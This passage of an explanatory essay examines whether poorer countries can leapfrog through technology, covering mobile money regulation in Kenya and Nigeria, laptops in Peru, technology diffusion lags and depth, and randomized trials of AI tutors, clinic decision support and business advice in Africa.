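M-Pesa passed five million customers in under two years, more than all of Kenya's banks combined. The banks lobbied the central bank to regulate it as a bank, and in December 2008 the finance minister publicly asked for an audit. The central bank left the service running and in 2010 allowed banks to use agents too. Kenya's *National Payment System Act, 2011* came into force only in March 2014, and detailed regulations followed that August. By then, 59% of adults were already active users of mobile money, according to the mobile operators' trade body GSMA.

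Kenya wrote its detailed rules after the technology had spread, but the most important protection, the trust account, was there from the start. An earlier Kenyan experiment suggests how much it mattered. In the 1980s the government promoted lenders outside the banking system to serve poorer households, with weak rules on their finances. Within five years, Ndung'u writes, big banks had absorbed some and the rest had collapsed, taking many poor people's savings with them. Those lenders could lose their customers' money by lending it, which Safaricom was not allowed to do.

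The central bank's method, which Ndung'u calls "test and learn", had drawbacks. From 2011 to 2014, the international body that sets standards against money laundering listed Kenya as having inadequate rules. Safaricom also became dominant enough that regulators had to press for M-Pesa to work with rival services.

### Why Nigeria's mobile money grew so slowly

Nigeria's central bank wrote its mobile money rules early. Its 2009 framework offered licences to banks and other companies but not to telecom operators, which it thought lacked experience with financial regulation and posed a risk to the financial system. Operators could only carry the messages. By 2014 the rules also barred them from letting customers use airtime to transfer money, the practice M-Pesa had grown out of. Ezechukwu (2021), in *Regulating Innovation for Financial Inclusion*, argues that shutting out the operators held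 the market back.

| | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Letter of no objection, 2007 | Licensing framework, 2009 |
| Telecom operators | Led from the beginning | Barred from leading until 2018 |
| Detailed rules | 2014, after mass adoption | 2009, before any service had a licence |
| Use of mobile money | 59% of adults active by 2014 | 1.3% had ever registered or used it by 2016 |
| Adults with any financial account, 2024 | 90% | 63% |

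The last row also counts bank accounts, so it understates the difference in mobile money. Administrative counts are higher than the survey figure but show no steady growth either. In FRED's *Use of Financial Services, Mobile Banking*, which reproduces International Monetary Fund data, registered accounts in Nigeria fell from 10.8 million in 2015 to 4.2 million in 2017.

Evidence from other countries supports Ezechukwu's argument. She cites a comparison of 22 countries by the economists Evans and Pirchio, in which mobile money grew explosively in eight. Seven of those eight had no restrictions on who could offer it. Mobile money failed to take off in eight other countries. All of them regulated it heavily, and seven required banks to lead or take a large part. Ghana's 2008 rules made operators work with at least three banks, and the banks had little reason to invest. In 2015 Ghana changed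 the rules to let operators apply for licences themselves, and by 2024, 81% of Ghanaian adults had an account.

Still, rules can't be the whole explanation. Kenya's second-largest operator launched a rival service in 2007, under the same central bank and for customers with the same needs, and it failed. Safaricom's size gave it an advantage, because a payment service becomes more useful as more people join it. The ITU's *Trends in Telecommunication Reform 2016* notes that M-Pesa belonged to the country's largest mobile operator. In *The (Non-)Emergence of Mobile Money Systems in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Lepoutre and Oguntoye (2018) similarly argued that Kenya could quickly assemble enough users and agents, while new companies in Nigeria had to recruit users from nothing. They partly blamed regulators for this, but also thought Nigeria might only need more time.

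They were at least partly right. FinDev Gateway (2026) reports that the number of mobile money users in Nigeria had grown from 5.2 million to 12.8 million by the time of a 2023 survey. The main trigger was a shortage of cash early that year, after the central bank redesigned the currency. Companies such as OPay, PalmPay and Paga, none of them a telecom operator, drove much of the later growth, according to Akintaro (2025, *World Bank*). Mobile money evidently needed a large network of agents, but it didn't need a telecom operator in charge. The operators already had thousands of outlets in 2015, but the rules prevented them from using those outlets to run a service of their own. Nigeria's early rules probably delayed mobile money by several years, though nobody can say exactly how many without knowing how it would have grown under different rules.

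### Energy use

Some hoped that poor countries could grow rich using less energy than today's rich countries once did, because efficient lamps, engines and refrigerators already exist. Van Benthem, an economist who had worked on energy scenarios at Shell, recalls in the Breakthrough Institute's *Leapfrog or Backfire?* that the company's planners assumed this would happen in China.

*Energy Leapfrogging* (van Benthem, 2015) tests the idea with data on energy consumption, prices and national income for 76 countries. If poor countries had leapfrogged, they would use less energy per head today than rich countries did at the same income, and their energy use would rise more slowly as their incomes grew. Economists measure this second effect with the income elasticity of energy demand, the percentage by which energy use rises when income rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.8, a country whose income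 grows by 10% uses 8% more energy. Prices matter because people use more energy where it is cheap, whatever their income.

Van Benthem found that poorer countries did not use less energy than rich countries had at the same income, and that their income elasticity of energy use was no lower.

The devices did improve, so something offset the energy saving. *Energy leapfrogging or not* (2015), a post on the economics blog Stochastic Trend, suggests as one explanation that people in developing countries now buy a different mix of goods. A family today can afford a television, a refrigerator and perhaps a motorbike on an income that would not have bought most of these in 1920s Europe. Each item is efficient, but families own more of them. Another possibility is the rebound effect, in which people leave a lamp on for longer because it costs less to run.

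The study shows that total energy use in these countries followed the old path. It cannot show that efficient technology saved nothing, because without it they might have used even more energy. Following the old path was hardly a failure for families, who got the light and cold food they wanted.

Solar panels have become far cheaper since then, and some poorer countries now buy them in enormous quantities. Pakistan became one of the world's largest importers in 2024. Solar power changes the source of a country's energy without changing how much people use. A country could therefore follow the old path that van Benthem found in total energy use while burning much less coal.

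It is less clear whether solar also lets a country skip the grid. ISS African Futures expects small local grids running on sun and wind to reach villages sooner than long transmission lines would, which is plausible for lighting, phones and small machines. But factories also need power at night, and until storage is cheap, a system that relies on sun and wind needs spare capacity for when they fail. Many solar buyers in Pakistan already had a grid connection and wanted cheaper or steadier power, so much of the country's solar boom supplements the grid. Where demand is growing quickly, new panels may supply extra power without replacing any fossil fuels.

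### Laptops in Peru

The One Laptop per Child programme gave cheap, sturdy computers to schoolchildren in more than 40 poor countries. Its promoters hoped that children could learn a good deal on their own without waiting for better schools.

Researchers in Peru used a lottery to decide which rural primary schools received laptops, so apart from the laptops, the two groups should have differed only by chance. VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child* summarises an early trial that found no effect on pupils' test results or enrolment after 15 months. Supporters could reasonably reply that 15 months is too short for a new way of learning to show benefits.

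The follow-up, *Laptops in the long run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), tested that objection in 531 rural primary schools over ten years, again using random assignment. It followed the schools to see whether results improved as teachers got used to the machines, and followed individual pupils through secondary school and towards university. The schools' academic results did not improve, and there was some evidence that pupils moved up through the grades more slowly. The pupils were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enrol at university, and those who reached secondary school did no better there.

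This evidence is much stronger than any available on M-Pesa, because the laptops were assigned at random. The children learned to use computers, but their wider cognitive skills did not improve. Teachers received some training but made little use of the machines in class, and the laptops did not make up for the schools' lack of good teaching. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a research brief by the same team, concludes that the next task is to find ways to build technology into everyday teaching.

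### Is the pattern more than hindsight?

Mobile phones and M-Pesa gave people what they lacked, a way to talk or send money over a distance. Whatever else the technology needed, such as scratch cards and shopkeepers, was already there or cheap to arrange. Laptops depended on a complement that was scarce and slow to build. In the energy case, the technology worked for its owners and disappointed only the planners, who had counted on savings that households had little reason to make. Mousa similarly argues that mobile money succeeded because it suited its setting and removed the constraint that was holding people back.

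"The constraint that was holding people back" has the same weakness as social capability, since one can always find it afterwards by looking at what worked. M-Pesa's developers misidentified the constraint at first. Vodafone, Safaricom's British parent company, had a UK government grant to develop a system for paying out and collecting microfinance loans. The team turned to people sending money home only after the system proved too hard to connect to the lenders' own systems.

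However, some of the evidence was available in advance. Before M-Pesa, Kenyans were already trading airtime for cash and sending banknotes home by bus. Someone looking in 2006 for things people already did in clumsy and expensive ways could have picked out money transfer. It is hard to think of similar evidence for the laptops, since rural Peruvian pupils were not known to be teaching themselves successfully with worse equipment.

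The pattern fits less well in cases other than those that suggested it. Nigerians had phones and relatives to support, and Kenyan customers of the rival operator had the same needs as Safaricom's, but both mobile money services disappointed. Adding the right regulation and a big enough network to the list of requirements could account for these failures, but if the list grows with each failure, it will eventually fit any outcome. Kenya was also atypical. By the end of 2015 there were 271 mobile money services in 93 countries, but Suri and Jack report that mobile money accounts outnumbered bank accounts in only 19 markets. Only about a third of registered accounts had been active in the previous 90 days.

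Some of those disappointments were slow starts. GSMA's *The State of the Industry Report 2026* (2026) counts more than two billion registered mobile money accounts, although only about 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries had mobile money as their sole formal account in 2024. A judgment of Ghana or Nigeria made in 2015 would have been too harsh, which is another reason to be wary of sorting cases into successes and failures.

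The pattern is therefore more useful for predicting failure than success. If a technology needs something scarce that nobody has arranged to supply, it will probably disappoint, but meeting every visible need does not guarantee success. Thurber's *Assessing Energy Technology Leapfrogs* proposes a framework for judging in advance which clean-energy leapfrogs are realistic. A fair test of the pattern would go further and have forecasters write down, before a programme starts, what it needs and who will provide each thing. Even that might have missed the problem in Peru, where the laptop programme trained teachers but the training did not change how they taught.

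## Does technology now reach latecomers sooner, and do they use it as much?

Researchers studied mobile money and school laptops because hopes for them were high, which makes them a poor sample of technology in general. The economist Diego Comin and several co-authors have assembled a much broader data set, covering 104 technologies in 161 countries over two centuries. They use it to estimate the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country, and the depth of use, which is how widely and intensively people use it once it has arrived. Adoption lags have shortened everywhere, most of all in poorer countries, but the gap in depth of use between rich and poor countries has mostly widened.

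### Why counting users is not enough

Older studies of diffusion measured the share of possible users who had adopted a technology, such as the share of farmland planted with hybrid corn. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, point out that this counts a company as an adopter whether one employee uses the technology or all of them do. They prefer measures such as card payments per person, which reflect both the share of people who have a card and how often they use it.

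How intensively a country uses a technology can make a large difference to its productivity. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that most of the difference in productivity between countries' cotton mills around 1910 came from how intensively the mills used their spindles and looms.

Depth can be expressed as the number of years a country is behind the United States. In 1990 Uruguay produced as much electricity per head as the United States had in 1949, so it was 41 years behind. Spain had as many personal computers per head in 2002 as the United States had in 1989. These lags don't show whether a country is behind because it started late, because it is poor, or because something else holds back its use of the technology.

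### Estimating a lag from the shape of a curve

Nobody recorded when most technologies first reached most countries. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found a way to infer the date from later records of use, and Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended it to measure depth as well. Leaving out a correction for wages and a term for general trends, their equation is:

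m = k + y + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

Here m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, such as kilowatt-hours generated or tractors owned, and y is the logarithm of national income. The technology was invented in year τ and reached the country after an adoption lag of D years, so in year t it has been there for t − τ − D years. The constants b and c are the same in every country, and Comin and Mestieri estimate them from the long records of the United States, Britain and France. Each country has its own D and k, and k gives the depth of use after a small correction for the lag.

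The lag can be estimated from the last term, which adds c/(t − τ − D) to each year's growth rate. This makes growth in use fast at first and then slower. Comin and Mestieri's average values imply that c is about 1.37 for technologies measured by output, so the term adds about 14 percentage points to annual growth ten years after arrival and less than 3 after fifty. If growth in use is still slowing sharply in one country but has become steady in another, the first country probably started later.

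Suppose two countries with the same income both get electricity in 1900, so they have the same adoption lag, but the second always uses half as much as the first. Ignoring income growth and the general trend, the second country reaches the first one's 1910 level in about 1917 and its 1930 level in about 1950. The gap in years grows from 7 to 20 even though the ratio of their use stays the same. A country can therefore receive a technology on time and still seem to fall further behind every decade.

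A country can adopt a technology later and still use it more. In a draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that Argentina adopted steamships and motor ships in 1868 and Japan only in 1901, yet Japan had more shipping tonnage. Single estimates can be unreliable, though. The model fits Japan's record badly because the Second World War destroyed most of its merchant fleet.

Comin and Mestieri discard about a third of their estimates because they are imprecise or imply that a country adopted a technology before it was invented. This usually happens when the records begin too late to show the early part of the adoption curve, where it bends. The method assumes that the curve bends the same way in every country. When they let the bend vary by country, the data were consistent with a common bend in 94% of cases.

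### Lags shrank and depth diverged

Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. In a draft of the paper, they add that this lag shrank by about four years for each decade later a technology was invented. The trend had lasted two centuries, so globalisation and computers didn't start it. Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The average for each technology ranged from 130 years for mechanised cotton spindles to 6 for the internet.

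The study compared 17 countries it classed as Western, including Japan, with the rest. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag before it reached a country fell by about 0.8% in Western countries and 1.1% elsewhere, so the gap in arrival times narrowed. But the gap in depth of use widened. Outside the West, depth of use averaged 47% of the Western level, and this share tended to be lower for newer technologies.

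The 47% is on a scale of productivity, not of the quantity of technology in use. In the model, a 1% drop in depth reduces that quantity by about 4.6%, so a country at 47% would use far less than half as much of the technology as an otherwise identical Western country.

The gap widened unevenly. It was small for spindles, ships and railways, and largest for telephones, cars, tractors and harvesters, with personal computers and the internet in between. Comin and Mestieri found that a steady decline fits the data somewhat better than a single break around 1860.

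They then asked how much of the world's income gap these differences could produce. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When they put their estimated lags and depths into a model of economic growth, the gap widened by a factor of 2.95, compared with 3.9 in the historical data. On that basis, they claim that technology diffusion accounts for 75% of the divergence. In the model, lags and depth each produced about half of the nineteenth-century divergence. In the twentieth century lags were converging, which on its own would have narrowed the gap. If depth had not diverged, relative incomes in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

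"Accounts for" doesn't mean "caused" here. The depth estimate includes the effects of anything that limits the use of a technology after allowing for income, such as taxes, bad roads and a lack of credit, and Comin and Mestieri don't try to identify which of these matter. Bad government could cause both shallow use and low income. The calculation also assumes that 25 technologies are representative of everything invented since the industrial revolution. It is good evidence about when each margin mattered, but it doesn't show that a government could close the gap by buying more tractors.

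Comin (2016), in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, suggests that latecomers are held back by a lack of know-how, which people mostly acquire by using earlier technologies. A firm that has used a predecessor can see what the new technology is for, so early adopters pull further ahead with each new technology. Comin concludes that leapfrogging is rare, because skipping the older technology also means skipping what people would have learned from it. He presents this as a conjecture, supported mainly by the fact that countries which led in a sector centuries ago tended to go on leading in it. His explanation fits the Peruvian laptops better than mobile phones, which people could use without ever having had a landline.

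### Did mobile networks break the pattern?

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), repeated the exercise for the World Intellectual Property Organization with newer technologies added, for a total of 31. The overall averages hardly moved. The mean lag was 41 years, and depth in developing economies was 53% of the level in advanced ones. A selection of their estimates:

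| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Depth in developing economies, relative to advanced ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

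The last row looks like a reversal. Developing economies were also at 110% for 2G networks and 98% for 3G. Fink and colleagues call this compelling evidence of leapfrogging and a sign that digital technology may now be narrowing the gap.

For the three mobile networks, however, the measure was how many people live within range of a signal, which is closer to arrival than to depth. Coverage also cannot exceed 100%, so latecomers are bound to close the gap once they build enough masts. The internet and mobile phones, which came earlier, are still at 44% and 43%. In Nigeria most people live within reach of a network, but only 38% of adults had recently used the internet in 2024. There is therefore a strong case that digital technology arrives almost at once, but so far only a weak one that it has ended the divergence in depth.

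Solar power's 56-year lag is an exception. It is counted from the first silicon cell, made at Bell Labs in 1954, when solar power was far too expensive to generate much electricity. A lag counted from invention includes the years when nobody had much reason to adopt the technology. The starting date would also matter a great deal for AI, which took decades to reach most countries if counted from the first neural networks, but weeks if counted from ChatGPT.

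### AI arrived almost everywhere at once

When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States, according to Fink and colleagues. Within a month the US share had fallen to about 25%, and it later settled near 20%. The World Bank also finds that ChatGPT is reaching users much faster than the internet did. No technology in the historical data spread across borders this fast, mainly because the phones, computers and networks ChatGPT runs on were already in place.

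Traffic shares are a poor measure of how many people in a country use AI. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so a fifth of the traffic is still five times its share of people. User counts are nearly as hard to interpret. Fink and colleagues report about 500 million unique ChatGPT users a month by mid-2023, while a later Microsoft study cites 400 million users in February 2025. Use surely didn't fall in between, so the two figures must measure different things.

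### How Microsoft counts AI users

The Microsoft study, by Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, tried to estimate the share of working-age people in each country who use AI. It combines three numbers:

- the share of Windows users in the country who visit AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude
- a factor for how many people have a computer or tablet
- the ratio of mobile to desktop internet traffic

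In a poorer country, much of the estimate can rest on an assumption about phone use. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of a country's Windows users visit AI services and its device factor is 0.2. Desktop users of AI are then 8% of the working-age population. If the mobile-to-desktop ratio is 1.5, mobile users are 12%. Multiplying the two shares gives an overlap of about 1%, so the total is 19%. Microsoft observed only the desktop use. The other 11 points come from assuming that the ratio of mobile to desktop use is the same for AI as for the internet in general.

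In these results, which cover late 2024 to mid-2025, the share of AI users averaged 15% worldwide. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore led with 59% each, followed by Norway with 45% and Ireland with 42%. The United States ranked only 23rd, with 26%. The averages for South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa were below 13%. The share of AI users was closely correlated with countries' income per head (rank correlation 0.83).

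Misra and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their estimates. They have little data for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. Where many people refuse to share data with Microsoft, as in parts of Europe, they blend the national figure with the global average. They combined eight East African countries, including Ethiopia, Tanzania and Uganda, into one region because there was too little traffic to treat them separately. They also set a minimum of 0.1 for the device factor, however few computers a country has, because lower values gave estimates that looked unrealistically low. This is sensible, but it means the figures for the poorest countries partly reflect this minimum.

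A more basic limitation is that the measure counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as a programmer who uses it all day. It is the older kind of measure that Comin and Mestieri criticised, which captures how many people use a technology but not how much they use it. The levels are also from 2025 and certainly out of date, though the ranking of countries may have changed less.

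### Counting only people who are online

AI use in poor countries looks much higher if one counts only people with internet access. Misra and colleagues report that only 27% of people in low-income countries have reliable access. If 8% of adults in such a country used AI (another invented number), that would be about 30% of those with access. Almost everyone in the United States is online, so its usage rate would stay close to 26%, slightly below the poor country's.

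AI use can correctly be measured as a share of all adults or of people online. The share of all adults shows who benefits now, and it reflects every missing complement, from electricity to an affordable phone. The share of people online shows how readily people take up AI once those obstacles are gone, and Misra and colleagues see substantial unmet demand there. They also criticise an earlier World Bank estimate, based on web traffic, for leaving out the roughly one-third of the world's population that is not online.

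Comparing only internet users, though, overstates how readily people in poorer countries take up AI. Where only a quarter of people are online, that quarter is likely to be younger, better educated and more urban than the rest, and so likely to take up AI sooner. As the others get connected, the share of internet users who use AI could well fall for a while, even as the number of AI users rises.

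Language is one reason to expect this. AI models learn from text, and the World Bank finds that a few languages dominate that text. Even with access to the same model, speakers of low-resource languages, which have little digital text, tend to get worse answers or have to use a second language. In many countries the people who came online first also read English or French, so the gap is partly hidden until others join them. The World Bank lists local-language support, along with skills and connectivity, among the main barriers to AI in public services in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

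### Firms

The World Bank reports that AI adoption among firms in developing countries has surged and now matches that of the United States. Yet the same report finds that developing countries still lag in adopting AI, and that the gaps are wider for more complex kinds of adoption and between large and small firms. The two findings presumably rest on different measures or sets of firms, but they would also fit a pattern of early arrival and shallow use. A firm may need only an afternoon to start using a chatbot for emails, but it needs data, managers and money to connect AI to its stock records or redesign a job around it.

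Poorer countries have fewer desk jobs, which are better suited to current AI than farming or street trading. The World Bank calculates that this explains only part of their lag in using AI. Firms give lack of knowledge and high costs as their main reasons for not adopting it.

The evidence fits Comin's conjecture quite well. Firms that already had complementary digital technology adopted AI quickly, and the more capable, productive and innovative firms used it in more sophisticated ways. However, such firms may be good at adopting any technology, so the pattern doesn't prove that they learned anything from the earlier technology.

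Surveys of firms, like counts of users, don't measure how heavily a technology is used. Misra and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which 78% of organisations used AI in at least one business function. An insurer that has automated its claims department and a hotel that has tried a translation tool would both count towards that 78%.

### Does AI repeat the older pattern?

AI has reached latecomers sooner than any earlier technology. The adoption lag fell from more than a century for steamships to a few years for the internet, and for AI it is almost zero.

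The evidence on depth supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. The strong link between income and AI use doesn't answer the question, since Comin and Mestieri's measure allows for richer countries using more of everything. Better evidence comes from firms, with those in poorer countries doing well on simple uses of AI and worse on complex ones. Nobody has yet estimated depth for AI as Comin and Mestieri did for tractors, and a few years of data would be too little to show where the curves will end up. Some countries also use AI much more than their income would suggest. In the Microsoft study, Jordan's share of AI users was about the same as Finland's.

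AI is probably repeating the pattern, but the gap in depth of use could close faster than it did for cars or electricity. A phone is cheaper than a car, and people can question a chatbot in ordinary language. Whether this reduces the need for know-how from earlier technologies depends on how much of the expertise AI can supply, which trials of AI tools have begun to test. The World Bank expects much smaller productivity gains in developing economies than in advanced ones if current patterns of work and adoption persist.

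For the theory of fixed stages, this means that a country without the prerequisites for a technology can now get it anyway, but will use it less intensively. That is a problem for governments in poorer countries, because the benefits of AI depend mostly on how intensively people use it, while some of its harms can begin as soon as it arrives. A fraudster, for example, needs only a model and an internet connection to write deceptive emails, and the victims need not use AI at all.

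## Can AI stand in for expertise that a country has not built up?

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Training more doctors takes decades, because medical schools need experienced doctors as teachers and secondary schools that can prepare their students. Good teachers and farm advisers are scarce for similar reasons. If AI can supply some of this expertise now, poor countries may be able to improve their services before they have trained a generation of experts.

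### The case for skipping

The argument for using AI in place of missing expertise is mainly about cost. A country that wants twice as many doctors has to train each one, but a model with some medical knowledge can advise a thousand clinics almost as easily as one. In the Kenyan clinics that Agweyu and colleagues studied, running the model cost about four US cents per patient. The World Bank expects AI to ease shortages partly by letting less experienced people do expert work, which is, strictly speaking, substitution rather than leapfrogging. For example, lower-level health workers could screen medical images that now wait for a specialist.

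David Nash (2026), in *AI & The Future of Development*, suggests that AI might let some countries adopt advanced services without building up manufacturing first. Living standards could rise a good deal even without much growth in national income. Nash also expects automation to threaten the factory jobs that helped earlier latecomers develop, and thinks both changes will probably happen at once.

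The World Bank (2026) makes the boldest claim. It said in August that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but only if governments quickly close the gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions.

The claim rests on the argument about scarce experts and on promising examples, not on a growth forecast. The forecast that the World Bank quotes is much more modest. In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in developing countries during the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year, so ten years with AI bring about as much growth as twelve years without it. In advanced economies, the same scenario raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year, so ten years with AI bring about as much growth as thirty years without it.

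The World Bank also acknowledges that there is little definitive evidence of AI improving growth or services at scale. In health care, only 0.2% of articles on the use of AI measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. For now, the case that AI lets countries skip building expertise depends on a handful of trials.

### Tutors

Education researchers usually measure effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

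Rori is an AI maths tutor that works over WhatsApp on a basic phone. It sets practice questions, gives a hint when a pupil is stuck and then shows a worked solution. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested it in 11 schools run by a private network in Ghana. Pupils in five randomly chosen schools used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week, and the other six schools carried on as usual. After about eight months, the Rori pupils had improved by 5.1 questions on a 35-question test and the others by 2.1. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations, and Rori costs perhaps $5 per pupil a year.

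That is a large effect for the money, but the trial was weaker than it looks. The researchers assigned 11 schools at random but analysed the 477 pupils as if each had been assigned separately, which makes the result seem more certain than it is. They also lost about 30% of pupils in the Rori schools and 20% in the others before the final test. Because Rori came on top of normal lessons, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the AI rather than the extra hour of maths. The research network J-PAL describes a much larger trial, with 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils, in *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*. The trial will assign individual classrooms at random and test whether the gains hold in different types of school.

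For *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) ran a six-week after-school programme in English in Edo State, Nigeria. A lottery among interested first-year pupils at nine state senior secondary schools gave 657 a place and left 671 as the comparison group. Pairs of pupils shared a computer and worked with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, for up to twelve 90-minute sessions. Teachers supplied an opening prompt and kept the pupils on task.

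The headline effect in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* is 0.31 standard deviations, on a test that also covered AI and digital skills, which the comparison group had little chance to learn. The effect on English alone was 0.23. More convincingly, the pupils also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year's work. In a World Bank review, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the paper's code and reproduced every table and figure.

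Rerunning the code can't fix weaknesses in the trial's design. Only 64% of lottery winners and 50% of losers took the final test, although the effect stayed positive when the researchers allowed for this. The comparison group got no extra sessions, so this trial too can't separate the effect of AI from that of more teaching time. De Simone and colleagues also project gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year, but this assumes that each extra session adds as much as the one before, which seems very unlikely.

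Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) avoids the problem of extra time by testing AI within normal lessons. Google and its partner Fab AI ran the trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone, and randomly chose half of the classrooms in each school and grade to use Google's Gemini model. Teachers in those classrooms used it in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks, while the other classrooms had ordinary lessons. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, although the plausible range is from almost zero to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside company to set and score the tests.

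In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, pupils who started ahead gained more. In Sierra Leone, the estimates imply a gain of only about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below average. De Simone and colleagues suggest that poorer pupils in Edo had to learn to use a computer first.

The gains are nevertheless much better than the results for laptops in Peru, where schools got the machines but teachers rarely built them into lessons. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned each AI lesson and led a discussion afterwards, and Google describes their role as just as essential as Gemini's. Some said that preparing the lessons had taught them new ways to explain familiar topics. Rori comes closest to replacing a teacher, since pupils worked alone and the adults in the room mainly fixed technical problems. All three trials last tested pupils at the end of the programme, so it is unknown whether they kept what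 they had learned. In a Turkish trial cited by De Simone and colleagues, AI could harm later learning when pupils used it as a crutch, which is one reason to check.

### Clinics

Kenya has a shortage of doctors, so clinical officers, who train for three years, provide much of its primary care. AI Consult, a tool built into the patient records of the private clinic chain Penda Health, checks what the officer types and warns of possible mistakes. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment with a nearly identical tool.

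In the 2026 trial, Agweyu and colleagues randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and followed 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range (45% lower to 8% higher) includes zero effect.

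The intermediate outcomes did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits without relying on the clinicians' own assessments. The odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were about 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan rose by about as much.

There are at least two ways to explain why better decisions did not clearly lead to healthier patients. One is that there were few failures to prevent, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway and Penda's regular audits may have already kept its standard of care high. Another is that the tool does help, but too little for a trial of this size to detect. The central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, each avoided failure costs about $8 in model fees, which would be excellent value. The researchers think they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect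 a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

Clinicians also often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious warnings and judged the AI's output safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in fewer than a fifth of cases, and the experts considered most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. The trial used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o. Current models are far better, but that will not help much if clinicians keep overruling them.

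### Businesses and farms

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the same difficulty with business advice. In an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, the researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant based on GPT-4. It is one of the few trials to measure what its users ultimately cared about, in this case revenue and profit.

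The study found no clear average effect. Its later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that businesses that were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those doing well may have gained over 15%. These subgroup estimates are less reliable than a single overall comparison, but the explanation for them is plausible. Strong and weak entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to act on.

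This complicates the World Bank's argument. The Bank cites studies of customer support, professional writing and programming in which AI helped less experienced workers do expert tasks. In those jobs, someone else has usually defined the task, and a worker can often tell quickly whether the result is good. An entrepreneur has to decide which problem to work on and may not find out for months whether the solution was right. AI seems to substitute better for an expert's knowledge than for the judgement to choose among an expert's suggestions.

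People need less expertise to use weather forecasts. In Telangana, in southern India, the monsoon brings 80% of the year's rain, and its start date varies a great deal from year to year, according to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 250 villages into a group that received a forecast of the start date, a group that received insurance and a comparison group. Farmers in the forecast group, which had 497 households in 100 villages, changed how much land they planted, their choice of crops, their spending on inputs and their work off the farm. The World Bank reports that some raised their farm spending by as much as a third, while others saved up to $560.

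The farmers evidently took the forecast seriously, but it is less clear that the trial tested AI. The World Bank calls the forecast an AI system, whereas J-PAL, in *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, refers only to advances in weather modelling. The forecast comes about 40 days ahead and would have been right in about 73% of the past fifty years, so farmers will sometimes plan for the wrong season.

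| Trial | Who decided what to do with the AI's output | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rori, Ghana | Pupils, mostly alone | Maths test | +0.36 standard deviations |
| Edo State, Nigeria | Pupils, with teachers guiding | English test; school exam | +0.23; +0.21 |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | Pupils, in lessons that teachers planned | Maths test | +0.26 |
| AI Consult, Kenya | Clinical officers | Treatment failure within 14 days | No significant change |
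| Business advice, Kenya | Business owners | Revenue and profit | No clear average change; strong firms may have gained, weak ones lost |
| Monsoon forecast, India | Farmers | Planting, spending and work | Changed |

These trials are better evidence that AI can improve a service that already has some trained staff than that it can replace experts, because none of them compared AI with the expert it might replace. The clinic trial, for example, compared clinical officers with and without AI. To show that a country could manage with fewer doctors, it would have needed a comparison with doctors.

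### Tools that failed in new settings

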